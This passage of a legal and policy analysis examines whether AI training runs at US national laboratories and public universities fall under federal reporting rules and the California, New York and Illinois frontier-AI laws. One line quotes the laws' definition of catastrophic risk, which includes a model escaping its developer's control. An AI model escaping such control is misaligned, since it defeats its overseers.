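The operator may still use the data for its own purposes, and it can ask the department for permission to claim copyright in software or data if this would help bring the work to market. If the department agrees, the government can use and adapt the work but normally can't distribute copies to the public for the first five years. The operator can't claim copyright in classified data.

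Liability for harm to outsiders is harder to assign. Under the standard clause on insurance, litigation and claims, the department normally reimburses the operator for outsiders' claims that insurance doesn't cover, except in cases such as willful misconduct by the operator's managers. An injured person might therefore sue the operator while the department ends up paying. A separate indemnity covers nuclear accidents but would not cover a cyberattack that used a laboratory's model.

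Reporting to the Department of Energy is mainly about research results. The department's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), an order that took its current form in August, covers papers, technical reports, scientific data and software from research that the department funds or supports. Model weights and training compute are not on its list of products, though weights might count as scientific data or software because the order's definition is open-ended. The order leaves out preliminary analyses and plans for future research, so it gives the department no advance notice of a large training run.

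The department has other ways to find out what its laboratories are training. It authorizes and pays for the work, and the data clause lets it inspect data and software at any reasonable time. None of this requires anyone to assess the model's risks or tell a regulator outside the department.

### Three routes for outsiders

An allocation of machine time leaves the user with the most control. Researchers who win one sign a user agreement and run their own programs. They normally pay for the time only if they keep their results private. Under the August order, results from users the department does not fund "may be provided" to it, consistent with their user agreements. Whether the department receives anything from an outside team's training run therefore depends largely on that team's agreement.

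The second route is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, between the laboratory's operator and an outside partner. Under the Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), the partner must contribute resources such as money, staff, equipment or intellectual property to the research. The work must fit the laboratory's mission and not harm the department's programs there.

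The department normally reviews each CRADA, but a contracting officer, the department official who administers the laboratory's contract, can instead approve a broad scope of work in advance. A project then needs no separate approval if the operator decides in writing that it falls within that scope. The contracting officer still adds the work and its funding to the laboratory's contract. Classified work can use this faster procedure only with specific approval from a federal security authority.

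The laboratory and its partner divide the rights to the results in their cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). A standard Department of Energy CRADA (2019) defines "Generated Information" as information, including data, that the parties produce under the agreement. This definition would probably cover model weights. Federal law also gives the partner the option of an exclusive license to any invention that a laboratory employee makes during the project, within a field agreed beforehand.

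The third route is paid work, which the Department of Energy used to call "work for others" and now calls a strategic partnership project. A sponsor pays the laboratory to do the work or provide the facility. The department's order *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) describes this as a way to offer highly specialized facilities when private ones are inadequate, and the work must not put the laboratory in direct competition with domestic companies. A developer that only wanted chips would struggle to meet those conditions, since commercial clusters are now far larger, but one that needed the laboratory's physicists or restricted data would have a better case. It is unclear whether the paid half of Lux falls under this order. Other federal agencies can also pay for laboratory work, under the department's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026).

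### Model weights in Genesis projects

Genesis projects can combine these routes. Lockwood notes that proposals for the March 2026 funding call essentially had to include an industry collaborator with a binding commitment. Companies that win funding must negotiate an "Other Transaction" agreement, a flexible contract outside the normal procurement and grant rules. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), the agreement lets the Department of Energy claim significant rights over new intellectual property. Team members also negotiate among themselves, and the department's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) includes an "AI Bridge Agreement" for teams that work with a laboratory.

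The laboratories' contracts now refer to these agreements. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) gained a Genesis clause in July, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's contract has the same text. The clause applies to only one funding call. Unlike the data clause from 2000, it mentions weights. Its term "AI Artifact" includes a model's architecture, parameters and weights, and the Bridge Agreement must divide the rights to the artifact.

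Rights in the project's data depend on whether the project is open or proprietary. In an open project, the funded partner can claim copyright in its data without asking permission, and the government gets unlimited rights in everything the partner delivers. In a proprietary project, the partner can normally keep data from the model-building stage confidential for up to five years. After that, the government's rights become unlimited.

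The partner in a proprietary project also needs approval before it gives non-public data or rights in the results to an organization controlled by China, Russia or another country of concern. For two years after the project ends, this requirement extends to organizations under any foreign control. Open-source licenses to the general public are exempt, so a company could need permission to license a model privately to a German firm, but these provisions would let it publish the weights for everyone.

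These terms determine who may use and release the model, but not who developed it. Even if they named a developer, a contract between the parties couldn't bind a regulator.

### Intergovernmental immunity

Even if a laboratory's operator counts as the developer, a state may not be able to enforce its AI law against the operator. The US Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law, and courts have based the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity on it. The doctrine dates to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing the Bank of the United States.

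Courts once read the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity as barring any state law that raised the federal government's costs, even indirectly through a contractor. The modern rule is narrower. In the Supreme Court's *United States v. Washington* (2022), Justice Breyer explains that a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. A neutral law can apply to contractors even if the government pays more as a result.

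The case concerned Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State. A 2018 state law made it easier for federal contract workers there to claim compensation, by presuming that their cleanup work had caused certain diseases. The federal government pays those claims, and it estimated that $17 million to $37 million was at stake. Washington relied on a federal statute that lets states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land. The Court unanimously ruled against the state because Congress can waive the immunity only in clear terms, and the statute didn't clearly allow a law that singled out the federal government.

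An AI law that covers every developer above the same compute threshold looks neutral, so *Washington* supports applying it to laboratory operators. A law aimed only at national laboratories would probably fail, as Washington State's law did.

But even a neutral state law may not apply to a contractor running a federal facility. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), a case about a privately operated federal nuclear plant, the Supreme Court said that such a facility is shielded from direct state regulation when it performs a federal function, unless Congress clearly allows that regulation. The Center for Progressive Reform says the federal government's immunity on its own property also extends to state liability rules.

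No court has decided how these two lines of reasoning apply to AI training. A duty to publish a safety policy might count as an ordinary requirement of doing business, while a power to delay or stop a training run on a federal machine would look much more like control of a federal activity. Courts also haven't decided whether the operator or the department is the developer when the operator's staff train a model that the department authorized. Immunity doesn't limit Congress, which could impose duties on the department and its contractors.

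### Four training runs

When laboratory staff train a model on a laboratory machine, the laboratory's operator is the most plausible developer. For AuroraGPT, that would be UChicago Argonne, whose employees built the model. The Department of Energy has a competing claim because it owns the machine and probably the weights. That claim would be stronger for a model the department ordered. For example, the department plans to have AI models developed for science under a 2025 law described in eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*. At the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the department would be the developer because it operates the laboratory itself.

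Treating the operator as developer also creates a problem when a new operator takes over the contract. The model stays with the government, so the former operator could still owe reports on a model it no longer controls, while the new operator did not train it.

If a company trains a model at a laboratory under an agreement, the company is usually the developer. It chooses the design, runs the training and decides on the release, while the laboratory acts much like a cloud provider. Using a federal computer for a commercial product probably wouldn't give the company immunity from a neutral state law, although a state order to shut down the machine would raise a separate question. The developer is less clear in a joint project. If laboratory scientists write the training code and prepare the data under a CRADA, both the company and the laboratory's operator have a claim to be the developer.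 If a sponsor pays laboratory staff to carry out the whole run, the answer depends on whether the law covers a sponsor that has a model trained for it. Public statements can also conflict, as with Genesis-Science-1, which Arcee is training but the department calls its own.

A university that trains a model with an allocation is likewise the most plausible developer. The laboratory approves the proposal and supplies the machine, but that is different from directing the project. The university's role as developer is more open to dispute when the team comes from several universities, or when laboratory staff do a large part of the work, as center staff did for Apertus. The research team is usually not a legal entity, so a regulator would have to choose among the members' employers or treat several of them as joint developers. A public university's status under its state's law is a separate complication.

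The hardest case is a classified model at a weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos or Livermore. A law that covers whoever trains a model would, read literally, apply to the laboratory's operator, Triad or Lawrence Livermore National Security, because its employees would do the work. But the federal government is more plausibly the developer in substance, because it would set the model's purpose, control the data and decide who could see the result. Immunity would also be strongest here, because designing and maintaining nuclear weapons is plainly a federal function. A state law that required the operator to publish details of the model would conflict with federal secrecy rules. Livermore has El Capitan, the largest public machine now running, so the training run hardest for a state to regulate could also be one of the largest.

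## Did the US federal reporting rule cover government developers?

The US federal reporting rule would have reached the companies that run the national laboratories and probably state universities, but probably not a federal agency that trained a model itself. The rule was part of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. It required companies to report large AI training runs to the federal government, and it required a wider group to report large computers. A federal rule avoids the immunity problem described above because intergovernmental immunity limits only the states.

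### What developers had to report

The reporting duties were in section 4.2 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). They concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as designing biological weapons. A company developing such a model, or showing an intent to, had to give the government information on:

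- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attackers
- who owned and who held the model's weights, and how they were protecting them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

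The order set interim thresholds and required the Commerce Department to replace them in consultation with other departments, including Energy. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
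|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | The same, but in a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single datacenter | No condition |
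| Who reports models | "Companies" | "Covered U.S. persons" |
| Who reports clusters | "Companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" | "Covered U.S. persons" |

Under the proposal, developers would have emailed BIS every quarter about training runs and computing clusters planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which developers would have had 30 days to answer.

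The 10^26-operation threshold was far above the compute used for any model a US national laboratory is known to have trained. AuroraGPT-7B took less than a thousandth of that. The biological threshold of 10^23 operations was much easier to reach. At 35% utilization, all of Frontier could perform that many operations in about five and a half hours, and a tenth of the machine could do it in a little over two days. A laboratory could therefore have crossed this threshold with an ordinary allocation by training a large model on DNA or protein sequences.

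It is less clear how the proposal would have treated other scientific models. BIS meant it for dual-use foundation models, but the notification duty applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, which, read literally, includes training a weather model. Aurora would need about 116 days for a run that large at the 10 exaflop/s it sustained with AERIS. Under the literal reading, the operator would have had to notify BIS, even though most of the follow-up questions concerned dual-use models.

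### "Companies" and "persons"

In ordinary English, a federal department is not a company, and a public university is hardly one either. The order's next paragraph has a much longer list of who must report clusters, so the narrower word "company" for models looks deliberate.

BIS nevertheless proposed a broad definition of "company" that covered corporations, partnerships, associations and "any other organized group of persons", whether or not they sought a profit. It gave academic institutions and research centers as examples. The definition would also have covered research teams with no legal identity of their own, since a team from several universities is an organized group. But the proposal had no procedure for deciding which member of a joint project should file.

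The notification duty applied to "covered U.S. persons" for both models and clusters. The term included US citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and any entity organized under the laws of the United States or a jurisdiction within it. That definition covers state universities and, read literally, the Department of Energy, which Congress created by statute.

However, a Commerce rule can't cover more than the law that authorizes it, which here was the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the President demand information from "any person" when necessary to administer the Act. The definition of "person", in the U.S. Code's *§ 4552. Definitions*, includes individuals, corporations and other organized groups, and "any State or local government or agency thereof", but does not mention federal agencies.

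The Act is better read as covering state agencies but not federal ones. Congress listed two levels of government but not the federal government, and US courts generally presume that "person" in a statute does not mean the federal government. The word "includes" leaves some room to argue that the list is incomplete.

BIS's definition of "company" repeats the Act's definition of "person" almost word for word, but omits individuals and state and local governments. A state university could have cited that omission to argue that BIS had deliberately excluded it. The argument would have been weak, because BIS referred to academic institutions and used the wider term when it set out the reporting duty.

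| Developer | Models, under the order | Clusters, under the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, such as the Energy Department | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Laboratory contractor, such as UChicago Argonne | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| State university | Probably | Yes | Yes |

### Applying the rule to laboratories and universities

The gap for federal agencies was smaller than it looks, because contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's laboratories. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory. If its staff had trained a model above the threshold, the Act would probably have given Commerce no power to demand a report. The President could still have ordered the department to report, since he doesn't need the Defense Production Act to get information from his own administration, but Section 4.2 didn't include such an order. The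 order did tell the Energy Secretary to develop tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear, chemical and other threats, but this didn't require the department to report its own training runs.

Laboratory contractors are a much easier case. UChicago Argonne and UT-Battelle are companies in the ordinary sense and "persons" under the Act. The operators of the weapons laboratories also fit the Act's definition of a defense contractor, which is any person with a federal contract to supply goods or services for national defense.

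A contractor could have filed the report and named the Energy Department as the owner of the weights, because the order covered ownership and possession separately. It might still have argued that the department was the real developer, since the department authorizes the work and probably owns the weights. The duty to report a cluster applied to whoever acquired, developed or possessed it. A contractor that runs a government machine on a government site probably possesses it, although the contractor could argue that it only manages the department's property.

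Classified models would have been harder to handle. The proposed section did not exempt them, and reporting began with an email to a Commerce address. The rule would have protected reports as confidential business information, but nuclear weapons secrets are subject to different controls. The Commerce and Energy departments would have needed a separate procedure before a laboratory such as Livermore could report a classified run.

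The Act removes most of the doubt about state universities because it names state agencies. The University of California would have been covered both as a state body and as the contractor for Berkeley. It could still have objected that the proposed rule was part of a program of industrial surveys, and that the Act defines the industrial base mainly in terms of "business concerns". However, the Act lets the government collect any information needed to administer it, and industry studies are only one example of that use.

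The rule most clearly omitted foreign users. A European university that trained a model remotely on Frontier would not have been a covered US person. The order separately directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs, but a laboratory that awards machine time to scientists probably would not count as a cloud provider.

### Did any public machine cross the cluster threshold?

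The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals 100 exaflop/s. At 35% utilization, a machine with that peak speed would complete 10^26 operations in about 33 days. Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified a numerical precision, so whether a machine meets the threshold can depend on whether one counts 16-bit or 8-bit operations.

| Machine | Dense 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | Dense 8-bit peak (exa-operations/s) | Above 100? |
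|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 14.4 | 14.4 | No |
| Aurora | 29 to 53 | 58 to 106 | Only at Intel's nominal 8-bit rate |
| El Capitan | 44 | 88 | No |
| Lux | At most about 12 | At most about 25 | No |
| Equinox (announced) | About 25 | About 50 | No |
| Solstice (planned) | About 250 | About 500 | Yes |

Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan were all in place by the end of 2024, but none clearly met the reporting threshold. Frontier's chips process 8-bit integers no faster than 16-bit numbers, so it was far below the threshold at either precision. Aurora could reach the threshold only on Intel's nominal rating for 8-bit integers. It was probably below the threshold too, because both the order and the proposal measured a cluster's capacity for training AI, and developers use 8-bit integers mainly to run finished models.

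El Capitan came within 12% of the threshold in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which does suit training. In sparse mode, its advertised speed doubles to about 176 exaflop/s. The order didn't mention sparsity, so someone using the highest figure on the data sheet could have concluded that El Capitan had to be reported. The proposed rule specified "without sparsity", which would have made clear that El Capitan was below the threshold. El Capitan mostly simulates nuclear weapons, but that would not have mattered because the test depended on what a cluster could do.

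The proposal's network condition is also ambiguous, because it didn't specify whether to measure one link or a whole node. Each of Frontier's links carries 200 gigabits per second, which is above the order's threshold of 100 but below the proposal's 300. A node's four links together carry 800. El Capitan and Aurora use the same network technology, so if each link were measured separately, none of the three would have been a reportable cluster under the proposal, regardless of computing speed.

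These results are consistent with BIS's estimate, in its Federal Register notice, that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. BIS described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024, had a capacity of about 100 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit.

Solstice would be the first US public machine to cross the threshold at either precision. If the rule were in force, whoever acquired it would have to notify BIS up to six months in advance. It is unclear who will own the machine, so the acquirer could be Nvidia, Oracle or Argonne's contractor. Equinox would stay below the threshold unless regulators counted 4-bit arithmetic, which would put it at almost exactly 100 exaflop/s.

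A machine below the cluster threshold, such as El Capitan, could still have been used for a reportable training run, because the duty to report a model applied regardless of the machine's speed.

### From a mandatory survey to revocation

Reporting began before BIS proposed its rule. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. BIS didn't name the recipients in its later notice, so it is unclear whether they included any laboratory contractor or university. The proposed rule would have turned this one-time survey into quarterly reporting.

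BIS accepted comments on the proposal until October 11, 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the proposal as unfinished in mid-November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). No final rule appears to have followed. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

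The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the legal power to collect them. That power comes from the Defense Production Act, and an older executive order had already delegated it to the Commerce Department. A later administration could therefore revive the reporting duty without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the Act in force. To cover federal agencies too, the President would have to order them directly to report.

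### Federal duties in December 2026

No general federal rule now requires a developer, public or private, to report a large training run. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, relies on cooperation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that it encourages companies to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. An earlier outline had suggested 90 days. The final order rules out requiring a license or advance approval.

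Federal agencies had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for this early access, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether its definition of a developer includes a laboratory contractor.

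The government still has some compulsory powers. In June, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. But the controls targeted particular models and did not create a duty to report training.

The other federal initiative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. In *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026), the commitments form four layers:

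- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the approach as self-regulation.

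The accord does not cover the national laboratories, because its commitments bind only the companies that made them, and neither the Energy Department nor any of its laboratory contractors signed. The accord places responsibility on "each company developing frontier models", which could describe a contractor such as UChicago Argonne if it trained one.

A signatory's commitments would presumably apply to a model it trained on Solstice, since they concern the company's own technology wherever the computer is. Nvidia's signature would not cover models that other organizations train on its chips. Arcee AI and Reflection AI, the two companies developing open-weight models for the laboratories, are not signatories. If Argonne's own staff trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on Solstice today, the Energy Department would probably know through its contract with the operator, but no federal AI rule would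 require a report to Commerce.

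## Do US state frontier-AI laws cover public universities and state laboratories?

With the federal reporting rule gone, the main binding duties on US frontier developers come from New York, Illinois and California. The New York and Illinois laws apply only to nongovernmental developers, which leaves out public universities. California's law has no such limit, but it is unclear whether it covers the University of California.

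The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first state frontier-AI law and has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law in July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

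### The threshold and the duties

All three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks, so a weather model would probably fall outside the laws, however large. The total includes operations the developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a model that finishes pretraining at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could later exceed the threshold.

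In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold. This wording matters for public laboratories because they often adapt other developers' models. A university that fine-tunes a company's 5 × 10^26 FLOP model with 10^23 FLOP of its own doesn't seem to be a frontier developer. The Illinois definition is shorter and less clear on this point.

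The heavier duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who must comply | Differences between states |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer | None |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
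| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | None |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | California and Illinois |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Illinois from 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each release | Large developers | None |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | None |
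| File a disclosure statement | Large developers | New York and Illinois, from January 2027 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | Illinois, from 2028 |

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of model behavior, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control.

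None of the three laws specifically requires a developer to announce a planned training run. The disclosure statement comes closest, because a large developer can't develop a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current one. It mainly has to list names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the New York regulator can ask for more.

### Public universities in New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a person with a list that includes individuals, companies, corporations and associations and ends with "or any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that the corporations on the list are nongovernmental too, so the definition leaves out the State University of New York, a public corporation created by state law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses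 almost the same definition, which would leave out the University of Illinois.

New York also exempts academic research. Its original law excluded accredited colleges engaged in academic research from the definition of a large developer, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The amended version exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State from the whole law, but only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California has no equivalent.

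The academic exemption matters mostly for private universities such as Cornell and Columbia, since the State University is already outside the definition of a "person". A private university that sold access to a frontier model would lose the exemption and could be covered, while the State University would lose the exemption but still not be a "person".

The RAISE Act covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, but its exemption for colleges applies only to those located in the state. The law could therefore apply to a frontier model from Stanford, a private university in California, if New Yorkers use it, while a Columbia model from the same kind of research would be exempt.

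Who employs the researchers could also matter. The Research Foundation for SUNY, a private nonprofit, administers the State University's research grants and employs many of the people who work on them. It is neither a government body nor an accredited college. If its employees trained a frontier model, any exemption for the State University would not automatically cover the foundation.

### What "person" means in California

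The California Legislature did not define "person" in SB 53, so whether the law covers public universities and state laboratories depends on how courts interpret that general term. Courts start with the statute's text and purpose, then apply presumptions about public bodies.

Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute excludes the states as well as the federal government. The US Supreme Court applied this presumption to a state in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), when it held that private whistleblowers can't sue a state under the federal False Claims Act.

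California courts apply a weaker presumption to their own state's laws. General words in a statute normally exclude public agencies, but courts have often applied that rule only where including an agency would interfere with its governmental powers. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act. The court was concerned that the act's heavy damages could undermine the districts' ability to provide education.

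The University of California has won on a similar point. In *California Medical Association v. Regents* (2000), an appeals court held that the university was not a "person" under the state's unfair competition law, which is in the same legal code as SB 53's main provisions.

But the state constitution entrusts the university to a corporation, the Regents, that is largely independent of the legislature. In *San Francisco Labor Council v. Regents* (1980), the California Supreme Court said the state's general rules for private persons and corporations can still apply to the university.

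The history of SB 53 gives some support to reading it as covering public bodies. The same senator wrote its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Morgan Lewis' *California’s SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements* (2024) quotes the earlier bill's definition of a person, which was limited to nongovernmental organizations. SB 53 has no such limit, and it requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

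This argument has two weaknesses. The legislature dropped the whole definition, and it may have done so simply to shorten the text, not to decide anything about public universities. It also named the University of California in SB 53's part on public computing, so it could have named the university here too.

On balance, the university should not assume that it is exempt. The concern in *Wells* is weaker here because reporting a dangerous incident interferes very little with teaching or research, and a fine of up to $1 million is small relative to the university's budget. An ordinary state laboratory, such as one within the Department of Public Health, would have a better claim to exemption because it is part of the state government rather than a separate corporation.

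### A University of California training run

If a University of California team trained a general language model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP on a state-funded computer and published the weights, the Regents would be the most plausible developer, since the team and its campus are not separate legal entities. State funding wouldn't change this, because an agency that merely paid for the computer would not have trained the model. An agency that ordered the model might have "initiated" the training, but it would have a strong argument that it was not a "person".

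If the Regents count as a "person" under SB 53, they almost certainly also meet its revenue test for a large developer, so the test wouldn't exempt the university from any duties. The university takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. SB 53 doesn't define gross revenues, so the university could argue that state appropriations and research grants don't count, but its hospitals' patient income alone is far above the $500 million threshold.

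The university would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it released the model, it would also have to publish basic facts about the model and summaries of its risk assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that under the similar Illinois rule, a developer can put the basic facts in a model card, the summary document that many research teams already publish with a model. Sharing the model between campuses probably wouldn't count as a release, since all the campuses belong to the same corporation.

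The test would make a real difference to a separate research institute with revenues below $500 million and donated computing time. The institute would not need:

- a published framework
- summaries of risk assessments, either for the public or for the state
- an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns.

The institute would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and protect its safety staff. However, California's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the attorney general could not seek one from the institute for failing to report an incident. An employee could still sue over retaliation.

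### The same run at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory

The Regents also run Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the Department of Energy, so they would still be the developer if the team moved there. The move would let them raise three federal defenses in addition to the argument about the word "person".

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. The Regents' contract to run the laboratory is such a contract, but the word "strictly" limits the exception. It would cover a contract term that forbade the university to publish a particular safety document, but not a term that only authorized the training run. SB 53 also lets developers redact documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, so duties under the law and the contract would conflict less often.

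This exception would be harder to use if the team were ordinary users with an allocation of machine time, because its rights would then come from a user agreement with the laboratory's operator. In this case the operator is the university, which is not a federal entity.

Another defense is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". It is uncertain whether a contractor's research counts as federal activity. Even if it did, the contractor would still have to report some incidents, such as unauthorized access to the weights that led to an injury.

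The university could also claim intergovernmental immunity, though that is a weaker defense against publication duties like SB 53's.

Berkeley's current machine, Perlmutter, is too small for the example to be realistic. It has about 7,000 Nvidia A100 chips and, at 35% utilization, would need around four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, could reach that total in 75 days. Livermore's operator is a private company, so it is more clearly a "person" than the Regents are, but its weapons work gives it much stronger defenses under federal law.

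The most important test of these laws could come in Illinois. Argonne's operator, UChicago Argonne, is a nongovernmental company controlled by the University of Chicago, which has revenues well above $500 million. If Argonne's staff trained a model above the threshold on the planned Solstice machine, the operator would appear to be a large frontier developer under the Illinois definitions. From 2027, it would need a disclosure statement before developing the model, and from 2028 it would also need a framework and an annual audit. Immunity would probably be strongest against the disclosure requirement, because that requirement would make federal research depend on a state filing.

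### CalCompute and Empire AI

California and New York are also planning or building public computers. California's, CalCompute, is still at an early stage. SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to design the cloud computing cluster, if possible within the University of California, and to report by January 1, 2027. Four of the members come from universities and national laboratories. The report must estimate the cluster's cost and recommend who should have access.

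The law sets no size for CalCompute and provides no money to build it. Even the planning provisions take effect only if the state budgets money for them. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a single project would have to occupy a cluster of about 13,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for 100 days at 35% utilization. A cluster that size would be larger than Argonne's planned Equinox and would be a major public investment.

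Researchers in New York's Empire AI consortium already share computers at the University at Buffalo. Members include the State University of New York, the City University of New York, Columbia, Cornell and New York University. The original plan called for more than $400 million in state and private money. The consortium's first system, Alpha, has 96 Nvidia H100 chips. In 2025, it announced a larger system, Beta, with 288 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

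| System | Chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Alpha | 96 Nvidia H100 | 9.5 years | 95 years |
| Empire AI Beta (as announced) | 288 Nvidia Blackwell | 15 months | 12.6 years |
| CalCompute | Not set | Unknown | Unknown |

The RAISE Act exempts the Empire AI consortium by name, although neither of the consortium's systems could complete a training run at the legal threshold in a useful time. The exemption would matter only if the consortium built a machine dozens of times as large as Beta, or if its members trained a frontier model on rented chips. It covers the consortium and a related institute, but not everyone who uses their computers, so a company that trained a model there would have to check whether the Act applies to it.

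### Should academic research be exempt?

Academic researchers need to train and examine models that companies don't control, but universities have fewer compliance staff than large AI companies. A legal duty that a company can hand to its policy team might discourage a small research group from doing this work. Academic work also tends to be more open, so outsiders can often inspect the methods and the model without a special report.

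The objection is that a model's risk depends on what it can do, so a model that can help design a biological weapon is no safer because a university trained it. Publishing the weights can even increase the danger, since the university can't take them back. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP already excludes ordinary academic projects. Apertus, the largest known model from a public machine, took less than a tenth of that. A team that can train a frontier model has access to hardware worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it can probably also produce a model card and an incident report.

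The objection seems stronger for the basic duties than for an annual audit or a full risk framework. New York's exemption removes all of these duties, including the duty to report an incident in which someone has died. Illinois law makes a smaller allowance. Giving others a model mainly for research does not count as deploying it, so it does not trigger the duty to publish a transparency report. This protects scientific cooperation without exempting an institution from its other duties.

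### Could federal law override the states?

Congress could override all three state laws but has not. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Trump administration's December 2025 executive order then called for a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created the group the following month.

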